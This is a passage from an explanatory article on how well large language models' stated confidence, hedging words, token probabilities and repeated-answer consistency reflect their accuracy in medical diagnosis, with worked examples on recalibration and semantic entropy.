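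The prompt can also ask for reasoning before the number: "Explain which findings support your diagnosis and which count against it. Then name the diagnosis and state your confidence from 0% to 100%." *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this order of explanation, answer and confidence. The model predicts the number from all the text before it, so objections in the explanation might lower the number, but an explanation that argues for one disease throughout could just as easily raise it.

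Finally, the doctor can send a second request that contains the case and the first answer: "Here is a case and a proposed diagnosis. How certain is it, from 0 to 100, that the diagnosis is correct? Reply with the number only." *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) used a similar two-step method. In the second step, the model had to rate the "uncertainty" of the answer on a scale where 100 meant certain. This wording is slightly risky because a model that took "uncertainty" literally would reverse the scale.

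Small changes in wording sometimes have a large effect on calibration. Han and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 simple school maths problems, and it solved 97% of them with an average confidence of only 84% and a calibration error of 24 percentage points. When they also asked it to explain its confidence score, the error fell to 9 points, although o3 didn't give an explanation. The same change made no difference to the calibration error of three other OpenAI models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested small models on questions about medical images, reports that the only rewording that consistently helped was asking for several candidate answers, and that written reasoning made little or no difference.

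### Percentages on medical exam questions

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and surgery. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, bringing the total to 1,965. Two doctors checked a fifth of them and found no change in clinical meaning. For each question, the models chose an answer and divided 100% among the four options.

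Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. (A plain average of the 12 models in the paper's table gives 74.4% and 72.8%, which is nearly the same gap.) Five of the models appear here:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
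| Gemini | 59.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

GPT-4o's confidence was 5.4 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, one of the widest gaps among the 12 models. If the reported standard deviations describe the spread across questions, and the spread is roughly bell-shaped, this gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. So a doctor with one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o would catch the error about six times in ten by checking the answer with the lower percentage. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

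Qwen2-72B was well calibrated only on average. Its average confidence over all questions was 57.7%, almost exactly its accuracy, but it reported nearly the same confidence for wrong answers as for right ones.

The less accurate models also tended to give higher percentages. Across models and specialties, accuracy and confidence in right answers had a correlation of −0.40. The pattern is loose, and it compares different companies' models, so it doesn't mean that a given model becomes less confident as its developer improves it. But the percentages are a bad way to choose between chatbots that disagree, since Gemini's 87% went with a lower chance of being right than GPT-4o's 64%.

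About a year later, Boie and colleagues found fairly small calibration errors in newer models. They tested six models on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large collection of medical-student questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.060 with 88.6% accuracy, and GPT-5 was just behind. Gemini 2.5 was right more often (90.4%) but overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. GPT-4o had the highest ECE, at 0.127.

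Some of this error is noise. The team calculated each ECE from only 100 questions. With that few, even a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% would be off by 2.4 points on average. ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so the paper is wrong to equate an ECE of 0.10 with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. For example, a model that always states 90% and is always right has an ECE of 0.10.

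The difference between specialties is the more useful result for a hospital. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that training data may cover dermatology better, but they didn't control for the difficulty of the questions.

GPT-4o's results also depended heavily on the test. Omar and colleagues found it underconfident, with an average confidence of 63% at 74% accuracy. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), which also used medical questions, found GPT-4o consistently overconfident and GPT-5 underconfident. The two studies used different questions and asked for confidence in different ways. A hospital therefore can't rely on a model's reputation for over- or underconfidence, and needs to test the model with the exact prompt its doctors will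 use.

### One diagnosis or five

Multiple-choice questions are easier than diagnosis because the right answer is among the options. *Verbalized Uncertainty in Medical AI* (2026) tested three LLMs on differential diagnosis, the task of listing the diseases that could explain a patient's findings. The models were overconfident when the researchers asked for a single diagnosis and underconfident when they asked for the five most likely. The study found no bias in calibration by the patient's sex or age, but there may have been bias for particular diseases.

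A plausible explanation is that the stated number changes less than the accuracy does. On the journal cases, o1-preview's accuracy was 52% for its first suggestion and 78% for its whole list. A model that stated 65% for both would be 13 points too high for the first suggestion and 13 too low for the list. Alternatively, the model may divide its confidence among five names, so each gets less. That could also explain why asking for several candidates helped with the medical images.

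### People and models on the same tasks

People are often overconfident too, so an LLM's percentages might be no worse than a person's. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared members of the public with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on five tasks: predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, identifying quick sketches, and answering two sets of trivia questions. Across 24 comparisons of how far estimated scores were from actual scores, the models did better than people in 13, equally well in 4 and worse in 7.

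Neither people nor models were very good at spotting their own errors on trivia. On the first set of questions, the AUROC was 0.50 for people and between 0.48 and 0.65 for the four models. Both did better on the sketches, with an AUROC of 0.79 for people and about 0.75 for the two models. None of the tasks was medical, so it's unclear how a doctor would compare.

In the last three tasks, Cash and colleagues asked people and models to estimate their scores before the main round and again after it. None of them were told their scores, so only the experience of answering could improve the second estimate. When identifying 20 sketches, people predicted an average score of 13.1, scored 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT predicted 13.2, scored 12.5, and then estimated 16.1, so its second estimate was less accurate than its first. Gemini predicted 10.0, scored an average of 0.93, and then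 estimated 14.4.

Claude Haiku 3.5 was the exception, as its estimates improved on both sets of trivia questions. On the first set, they fell from 14.8 to 13.7, closer to its actual score of 13.2. Claude Sonnet improved on one set and got worse on the other. These were free chatbots from late 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a doctor who asks a chatbot at the end of a shift how many of its diagnoses were right shouldn't put much weight on the reply. The models never received their actual results, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do with them.

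### Whether overconfidence has shrunk

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, which gave an average confidence of 88% across all the tests and were right 79% of the time. The overconfidence came from the harder tests, such as logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam. Nearly all the models were underconfident on easy science trivia.

The LifeEval test varies the difficulty of a question and nothing else. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. For guesses within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, when the actual probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, when the actual probability was 92.0%. The actual probability rose by 82 percentage points from the hardest version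 to the easiest, but the models' stated probability rose by only 46.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when they find it in people. It can occur without any general tendency toward overconfidence, because confidence that follows accuracy only loosely will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, gave confidence levels that were closer to the true probability than other models did. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes gains like these to the models trying alternatives, checking answers and backtracking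 in their working.

More reasoning doesn't always help. With GPT-5, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that raising the reasoning setting from low to standard cut the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117, but the high setting was slightly worse than standard, at 0.121. The best models in that test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester at 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time.

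A model can also reduce its calibration error by stating lower numbers for everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, Han and colleagues found that o1 answered 8% correctly with an average confidence of 93%. The later o3 answered 20% correctly with an average confidence of 55%, and its calibration error was 34 points, compared with 83 for o1. Random confidence numbers between 0 and 100 would have given o3 an error of 36, and its accuracy had no visible relation to its stated confidence. o3 was also underconfident on the school maths problems. Its average confidence was lower on the exam than on the maths, so it did respond to differences in difficulty between the tests, though not visibly between questions within the exam.

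The best results on this exam have improved since then. In August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had a top accuracy of 25.3%, with a calibration error of 50 points. In late 2026, the leader on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. The runner-up had 46.5% and an error of 20, the lowest on the board. These are root-mean-square errors, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. If a model's accuracy is a, and random numbers replace its stated confidence, the error is roughly

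√(1/12 + (a − 0.5)²)

which is about 29 points for both models. The leader's percentages were therefore worse calibrated than random numbers, while the runner-up's were better.

Some of the progress in calibration comes from higher accuracy. A model that always states 90% has an ECE of 0.40 when it is right half the time and an ECE of zero when it is right 90% of the time, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. All six models in Boie and colleagues' test had accuracies between 84% and 92%, so a model that always stated about 90% would have looked quite well calibrated there.

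The overconfidence returns on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The team removed 13 unsuitable problems. For the remaining 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved 10.3%. Choosing problems with high estimates exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because it favors estimates that are too high by chance, but this can hardly explain a gap of 51 points.

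The percentages were still useful for ranking the problems. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or above, compared with 5 of the other 70. Someone with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with the highest rated, without taking the percentages literally.

A model's stated confidence can also fail to match its accuracy within one area of medicine. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most of the test conditions, with average confidence typically between 75% and 85%. When signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease conflicted with signs of depression, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials, but its average confidence was still 72.8%. Nine trials are too few for a reliable accuracy figure, but the result shows that a model that is cautious overall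 can be overconfident about patients who are hard to diagnose.

Overconfidence has therefore shrunk on questions that the models usually get right, sometimes turning into underconfidence, but it persists on questions they usually get wrong. Doctors are more likely to ask for help with cases like these.

### Recalibrating on local cases

Recalibration means relabelling a model's percentages to match a hospital's own records. Staff run the model on past cases with confirmed diagnoses, sort the answers by stated confidence, and count how many in each group were right. From then on, software replaces the stated percentage with the observed one. Here is an invented example with 500 reference cases:

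| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Observed accuracy (new label) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 156 | 78% | 72–83% |
| 90% | 150 | 102 | 68% | 60–75% |
| 80% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 45–64% |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 28–54% |

If the model now states 95% for the man's pulmonary embolism, the doctor sees 78% and knows that about one such answer in five is wrong. On the reference cases, the ECE falls from 0.204 to zero. On new cases it will be a little above zero, because the observed figures are estimates. The AUROC stays at 0.65 because the new labels leave the answers in the same order.

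The table has no row for an answer stated at 85%. To fill such gaps, a statistician can fit a curve to the log-odds, where p is the stated confidence and q the corrected one:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

With a = −0.67 and b = 0.66, this formula reproduces all four rows to within about one percentage point and turns 85% into 62%. A b below 1 means the model's percentages are too spread out, and the negative a lowers all of them.

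The reference cases need to resemble the patients the doctor will see. Boie and colleagues found a threefold difference in ECE between specialties, which is a reason to make a separate table for each. But 500 cases divided among 20 specialties leave only 25 for each table. Confirmed cases can also be unrepresentative. If a hospital scans only patients whose diagnosis is in doubt, the reference set will contain too many hard cases, and the new labels will be too low for everyone else.

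Recalibration is of little use when a model gives nearly all its answers the same confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90 and 100 for all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5, and 82.9% of the answers were right. (The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of how they were written, so the true accuracy may be higher.) A hospital that recalibrated similar results as one group would relabel every answer 83%, which wouldn't help a doctor choose which answers to check.

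Dividing the group more finely could help if answers given 99% confidence were right more often than those given 95%. But this requires many more cases, and models often round their numbers. On LifeEval, the models without long reasoning stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers. The percentages from Anthropic's Fable 5 were more informative for Sánchez. On the same questions, it was right on 94.8% of the 97 answers it put at 90% or above, and on 65% of the 20 it put in the 80s.

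More elaborate corrections can have the same problem. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) compared several calibration methods on two small models that answer questions about medical images. On the hardest set of questions, which required several steps of clinical reasoning, none of the methods made stated confidence better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A recalibration table can also go out of date when the developer updates the model. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, the ECE was 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.069 for its successor, Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an ECE of 0.344 against 0.188. Suppose the table shows that answers stated at 95% are right 78% of the time. If an update raises the accuracy to 95%, doctors who still use the table will order scans that their patients don't need. If the update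 lowers the accuracy to 60%, they will fail to check diagnoses that they would have checked with an up-to-date table.

The hospital should therefore keep the model version and the prompt fixed, and test both again on recent cases before changing either. Fifty new answers with a stated confidence of 95% are usually enough to reveal a large shift in accuracy. About 39 of them will be right if accuracy is still 78%, and 47 or 48 if it has risen to 95%. Reliably detecting a fall from 78% to 70% would take more than 200 answers.

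## Whether words such as "likely" carry a stable meaning

A hospital could also make a recalibration table for words. If 70% of the diagnoses a model called "likely" in the past were correct, a doctor could read "likely a pulmonary embolism" as a 70% chance. This works only if the model uses "likely" the same way for the next patient as it did for earlier ones.

Chatbot designers have good reasons to want words to convey confidence reliably. A hedge fits into an ordinary sentence and takes almost no extra computation, whereas some numerical methods need many calls to the model or an extra network (Liu and Cohan, 2026, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*). A vague word can also be less misleading than a number. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) that a figure such as 65% suggests a calculation that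 may never have taken place. Researchers have still mostly studied numbers, which are easier to score. In the 53 papers that Ulmer and colleagues reviewed, 61% of the methods used numbers, and only 19% had the model work hedges naturally into its answer.

### Two tests of a hedge

One test measures how often answers containing a hedge such as "likely" are correct. The other compares the hedge with the model's internal confidence, which researchers often estimate from sample consistency, or how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

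A model's hedges can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose an LLM gives pulmonary embolism as the diagnosis in 20 out of 20 replies for each patient like the man with chest pain, but only half of these patients have one. "Almost certainly" would then match the model's internal confidence but badly overstate its accuracy. The doctor needs hedges that pass the accuracy test. The internal test helps developers find the fault, because a mismatch between a model's words and its consistency indicates a problem with wording, in addition to any problem with knowledge.

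Neither test requires the model to use words as people do. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was about 90% likely to be right, that would be odd, but a hospital could learn what the model meant by it.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested seven models on seven sets of questions, including the medical exam collection MedMCQA. For each hedge, they measured how often answers containing it were right, then used that rate to predict accuracy on new questions. The calibration error averaged 8.2 percentage points when the new questions came from the same set and 17.7 points when they came from a different one. When the models stated their confidence directly as a percentage, the error was 16.6 points.

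The apparent advantage of words over numbers in the 8.2 result rests on an uneven comparison. The researchers used what amounts to a recalibration table for the words but took the percentages at face value.

The ranking of hedges by accuracy also changed from one set of questions to another. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking in every set and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.21, and the best model reached only 0.37. The accuracy of answers given with a particular hedge mostly rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole set. So how often a "fairly certain" answer was right depended a good deal on how hard the questions were, and a doctor can't easily tell how hard her patient's case is.

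### Matching hedges to repeated answers

In the internal test, Liu and Cohan prompted the model to answer briefly and hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence. A second LLM identified the hedge in each sentence and merged variants of the same phrase. Sentences without a hedge formed a separate "no hedge" group.

The researchers then put the same question to the model 20 more times. A judge model compares the original sentence s with each new reply k and sets xₖ to 0 if they agree, 1 if they conflict, and 0.5 if the reply doesn't settle the matter. The internal confidence in the sentence is

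conf(s) = 1 − (1/20) × Σₖ xₖ

The internal confidence of a hedge h, on one set of questions, is the average over the S sentences that contain it:

C(h) = (1/S) × Σₛ conf(s)

Suppose the model writes "This is likely a pulmonary embolism", and of 20 new replies, 14 agree, 4 name a heart attack and 2 are unclear. The xₖ add up to 4 + 1 = 5, so conf(s) is 0.75. If the only other two sentences with "likely" have confidences of 0.95 and 0.55, C("likely") is also 0.75.

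Finally, the researchers check whether this average holds for new sentences with the same hedge. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they take the absolute difference between C(h) and the confidence in each new sentence, then average the differences to get an error. For GPT-5, the error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. So someone who had learned GPT-5's hedges on one kind of question would misjudge its internal confidence on another kind by about 26 percentage points. Some error would remain even if the hedges never changed their meaning, because sentences with the same hedge differ in confidence, so the evidence that the meaning shifts is the increase from 0.11 to 0.26.

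Gemini 3.1 Pro seems much steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges hardly differed from one another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their internal confidences was only about 8% of the mean. Words that mean nearly the same thing are bound to look fairly stable, and they are not much use to a reader.

Results for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B show how far a word can move:

| Hedge | Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | Spotting invented content (HaluEval) | Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | Science exams (SciQ) |
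|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Answers marked "possibly" on the science exams were far more consistent than answers marked "likely" on the hard factual questions. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 70% would overestimate the model's internal confidence on one set of questions and underestimate it on another.

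### Hedging at all and choosing a hedge

With the "no hedge" group included, the order of the hedges appeared more stable across datasets than their values. When Liu and Cohan removed that group, the average rank correlation between datasets fell for 11 of the 13 models. It fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 0.68 to 0.80.

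One item that nearly always ranks first can inflate the whole correlation. If the order of three hedges completely reverses between two datasets, the correlation is −1. Adding "no hedge" at the top of both lists raises it to +0.2, though the hedges are as unreliable as before.

A doctor could therefore pay some attention to whether a model hedges, and much less to which hedge it uses. Even the absence of a hedge is not an entirely reliable sign of higher confidence. On the science exams, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average internal confidence of 0.74, lower than the 0.81 for sentences with "most likely".

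Changing the prompt didn't fix this. When Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence, the hedges became less distinct in all four. (Training may do better than prompting, as a later section discusses.)

None of the 11 datasets is clinical. MMLU includes some medical exam questions, but the other datasets cover subjects such as trivia, school science and reading comprehension. The answers were also short, and the researchers turned off the models' long reasoning or kept it to a minimum. A real diagnostic reply might run to several paragraphs with a dozen hedges. The extraction step would also need changes, because it counted "often" as a hedge. In "pulmonary embolism often causes a fast pulse", the word describes how common a sign is and expresses no doubt.

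It's hard to say which of GPT-5's two errors a hospital should expect. A clinic that sees one kind of patient resembles a single dataset, so the error there might be closer to 0.11. An emergency department is less like a single dataset, because it sees chest pain, rashes and confusion in the same shift, with difficult cases mixed in with easy ones.

### Tone as well as hedges

A reply can sound confident without containing any particular phrase. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) measured this linguistic assertiveness by training GPT-4o to predict people's ratings of how assertive 800 texts sounded. They then had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and give an uncertainty score. They adjusted these scores to fit accuracy on a separate set of statements.

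The correlation between this adjusted score and the assertiveness of the explanation was only 0.3, and the explanations sounded too sure when the score was low. The tone of a reply therefore often did not match its score, and a reader who relied on the tone would have missed many of the low scores.

The team also asked 467 Americans to rate explanations. Their ratings correlated even more weakly with the model's certainty, at 0.145. However, for this survey the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each explanation in a more assertive and a less assertive version, which by itself weakens any link between tone and certainty. The 0.3 correlation is therefore a fairer estimate of how well a model's wording reflects its certainty. It comes from an old model and from political fact-checks, so a medical replication on current models would be useful.

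### What human speakers take into account

How people hedge depends on more than probability, and Ulmer and colleagues draw on decades of linguistic research to list the other factors. People hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, when the consequences are serious, or when they don't want to answer for a mistake, and they may drop a hedge to be persuasive. Listeners partly allow for this. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, though the two were equally common.

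A cardiologist who tells a junior doctor that a torn aorta is "possible" may think the chance is 3% but mention it because missing it could kill the patient. The junior doctor can usually work this out because she knows the cardiologist's job, what he has seen of the patient and perhaps how he normally talks. People differ in what they mean by such words, but each person tends to use them fairly consistently.

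LLMs respond to social cues too, but not in a consistent pattern that a reader could learn. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. In a neutral setting, most models either gave no indication of confidence or used only words or only numbers. When the role involved a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The link between how confident the wording was and whether the answer was right varied drastically with the role, and across the team's tests it ranged from perfect to reversed.

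This fits the earlier evidence that models copy hedges from their training text. It also suggests a practical risk that a prompt beginning "You are a junior doctor reporting to a consultant" will change the hedges without changing the diagnoses.

Doctors are not a very high standard for comparison. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* examined 420 records in which junior doctors gave a single diagnosis, and found that 74% included no word or number for uncertainty. But when doctors do hedge, it can be informative. *Diagnostic accuracy of clinical examination to identify life- and limb-threatening injuries* found that trauma doctors' diagnoses were right less often when worded with "possibly", "maybe" or "rule out" than when worded with "likely", "probably" or no hedge.

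### How readers turn words into percentages

Even if a model used "likely" consistently, readers might not agree on what it meant. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how members of the public, many of them patients, interpret such words:

| Word | Pooled average | Lowest and highest study averages |
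|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 72% | 66% and 94% |
| "probable" | 70% | 66% and 73.9% |
| "possible" | 43% | 36.9% and 62% |
| "unlikely" | 18% | 13.3% and 27% |

The average estimates are sensible, but individual estimates vary widely, from 0% to 85% for "unlikely" and from 20% to 100% for "probable". A developer could have a model use each word in line with its average estimate and still mislead many patients.

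In the pooled studies, people gave "common" a slightly lower probability for severe events than for mild ones (43% against 50%), the opposite of the deafness result. The results probably differ because people assume severe events are rarer, while the deafness experiment held the base rates equal. A patient who reads "possible cancer" could overestimate or underestimate the probability.

Doctors' average interpretations of a phrase agree more closely than their individual ones. *Communication in radiology* reports a study at a cancer centre in which radiologists and the doctors who refer patients to them scored phrases for certainty. "Suggestive of" got a mean of 7.8 from the radiologists and 7.59 from the referring doctors, but individual scores for many terms varied widely.

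"Cannot be excluded" is worse than any of these because it isn't an estimate. It is literally true whether the chance of a torn aorta is 2% or 60%. It is also unclear whether the writer thinks the disease is a real possibility or simply lacks the test that would rule it out.

One response is to represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities instead of a single number. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) does this to assess both radiologists and language models. In one of the paper's examples, "likely" has the density 4p³ for a probability p between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.8. If this described a population of readers, about 13% of them (0.6⁴) would put "likely" below 60%, and about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) would put it above 90%. This lets researchers measure calibration more realistically, but it doesn't help an individual reader decide which probability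 the writer had in mind.

### Three ways to write the sentence

Suppose the model's reply about the man with chest pain is "This is likely a pulmonary embolism, but a heart attack or a torn aorta cannot be excluded." Here are three ways to rewrite it, with invented probabilities:

| Format | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Fixed word scale | "Pulmonary embolism is likely, a heart attack is unlikely and a torn aorta is very unlikely." (A key defines likely as 60–80%, unlikely as 10–30% and very unlikely as under 10%.) |
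| Word with a number | "Pulmonary embolism is likely (70%), a heart attack is unlikely (20%) and a torn aorta is very unlikely (5%)." |
| Stated reason for doubt | "Pulmonary embolism fits best because the pain gets worse when he breathes in, but the only blood test for heart damage was an early one, and no scan has shown the aorta." |

A fixed scale works if everyone knows what its terms mean. Radiologists have had some success with such scales. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* cites a study in which radiologists' certainty scores for appendicitis correlated strongly with what pathologists found after surgery. Referring doctors also seem keen, and 86% of those at the cancer centre favoured a standard vocabulary.

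For patients, an official definition evidently doesn't displace a word's everyday meaning. On the European Commission's scale for drug side effects, "rare" means between 0.01% and 0.1%, but the public's average estimate is 10%, at least a hundred times too high. In two large studies that Andreadis and colleagues cite, about 70% of people misread the Commission's terms.

The bands also need to be narrow enough to guide treatment. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* used three: under 10%, 10–90% and over 90%. These may be fine for deciding which reports are clear, but the middle band includes both a 15% and an 85% chance of appendicitis, which a doctor would want to treat differently.

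Adding a number removes most of the ambiguity for the reader. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues compared, a majority preferred numbers, either alone or with words. Ulmer and colleagues write that people tend to prefer giving their own uncertainty in words but receiving other people's in numbers. The drawback is that "70%" may look more exact than it is. Readers usually take round numbers as approximate, which helps a little, but a number from a badly calibrated model is still wrong even if the reader understands it correctly.

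Unlike the other two formats, a stated reason shows the doctor what to do next. Here she should repeat the blood test and order a scan that shows the aorta. She can also check the reason against the notes, which she can't do with "70%". But she can't tell from it how large the doubt is, and a fluent reason may have little to do with why the model's answers vary. Ulmer and colleagues want models to explain their uncertainty, but acknowledge that explaining even an ordinary prediction remains difficult. So she should treat the reason as a claim about the patient, which she can verify, rather than as a report on the model's inner workings.

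The number and the reason make up for each other's main weakness, so a hospital would probably do best to show both. If it also wants to show a word, software could choose one based on the recalibrated number, for example by printing "likely" only for values between 60% and 80%. The word would then cover the same range for every patient, regardless of the role the prompt gave the model or how its training text used the word.

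## Measuring confidence from word probabilities and repeated answers

Software can estimate confidence in a diagnosis without asking the model how sure it is. It can read the probabilities that the network computed while writing the diagnosis, or it can give the model the same case many times and count how often the diagnosis changes. Hedging habits that the model picked up from its training text affect these estimates less than they affect its own reports of confidence.

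### Reading the probability of the words

On a multiple-choice exam, the answer is a single letter, and the software reads that letter's token probability. A written diagnosis usually takes several tokens, t₁ to tₙ, and the probability of the whole phrase after a prompt x is the product

P(t₁…tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁…tₙ₋₁)

If "pulmonary" has a probability of 0.60 and "embolism" then has 0.99, the phrase has 0.59. Long phrases get low products just because they have more factors, so researchers often average over the tokens instead. Perplexity is one such average:

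perplexity = P(t₁…tₙ | x)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is 1 when the model assigns every token a probability of 1, and it increases as the tokens become less probable. The perplexity of "pulmonary embolism" is 1.30.

The network computes these probabilities anyway, so the measure needs almost no extra computation per answer. But it can be used only if the developer releases the probabilities. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had to leave Claude and Gemini out of *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* because neither supplied token probabilities to outside programmers at the time.

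Variation in wording causes more trouble than limited access to word probabilities. Suppose a model's reply about the man with chest pain could begin with "pulmonary embolism" (50%), "PE" (20%) or "a clot in the lung" (10%). The model has put 80% on one disease, but if the reply begins with "pulmonary embolism", software that reads only the probability of those words reports 50%. For models that reason at length, the probability can instead be too high. The reasoning has usually settled the diagnosis before the answer begins, so the token probability can be close to 100% even if the reasoning was unsound.

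### Asking again and grouping the answers

To measure sample consistency, the software sends the same prompt n times, with the temperature above zero so that the replies can differ, and computes

consistency = (number of answers that give the most common diagnosis) / n

Measuring confidence from repeated answers works with any chatbot because it uses only the text of the replies. However, it requires generating several answers instead of one, and someone has to decide which replies name the same disease.

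Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a related measure, semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the model's answers after grouping them by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out the full procedure. The software samples about ten answers from one model. A second model then checks pairs of answers: given the question, does A imply B, and does B imply A? If both hold, the two answers go into the same group. A new answer has to match only the first member of a group, and if it matches none, it starts a new one. The semantic entropy is then

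SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log₂ P(c | x)

where P(c | x) is the probability of group c. If the developer releases token probabilities, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Otherwise it uses the share of answers in each group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler "discrete" version works about as well.

Here are ten invented answers about the man with chest pain:

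| Group | Wording of the answers | Share, p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lung | "Pulmonary embolism" (three times), "PE", "Acute pulmonary embolism", "Pulmonary thromboembolism", "Blood clot in the lung" | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Heart attack | "Heart attack", "Acute myocardial infarction" | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Torn aorta | "Aortic dissection" | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The consistency is 70% and the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits, on a scale from zero, when all ten answers agree, to 3.32 bits, when all ten differ. Without grouping by meaning, the ten answers contain eight different wordings and their entropy is 2.85 bits, which makes the model look almost completely uncertain. If the answers arrive in the order of the table, grouping them takes 11 comparisons, each in two directions. The comparisons are short questions that a small model can handle.

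Unlike consistency, entropy depends on how the minority answers are split among diagnoses. If the three minority answers had all been heart attack, consistency would still be 70%, but entropy would fall to 0.88 bits.

The result depends on how strictly the second model compares meanings. "Acute pulmonary embolism" implies "pulmonary embolism", but not the reverse, so a strict model might put the acute diagnosis in its own group. The entropy would then rise to 1.57 bits even though no diagnosis had changed. Farquhar and colleagues show a similar failure in which their software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. In medicine, the right strictness depends on the decision. The difference between "pneumonia" and "viral pneumonia" may matter to a doctor choosing an antibiotic but not to one deciding whether to admit the patient.

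Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If seven of them name an embolism, the model's long-run rate of giving that answer could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. This range doesn't measure how often the model is right.

### Open-ended cases and exam letters

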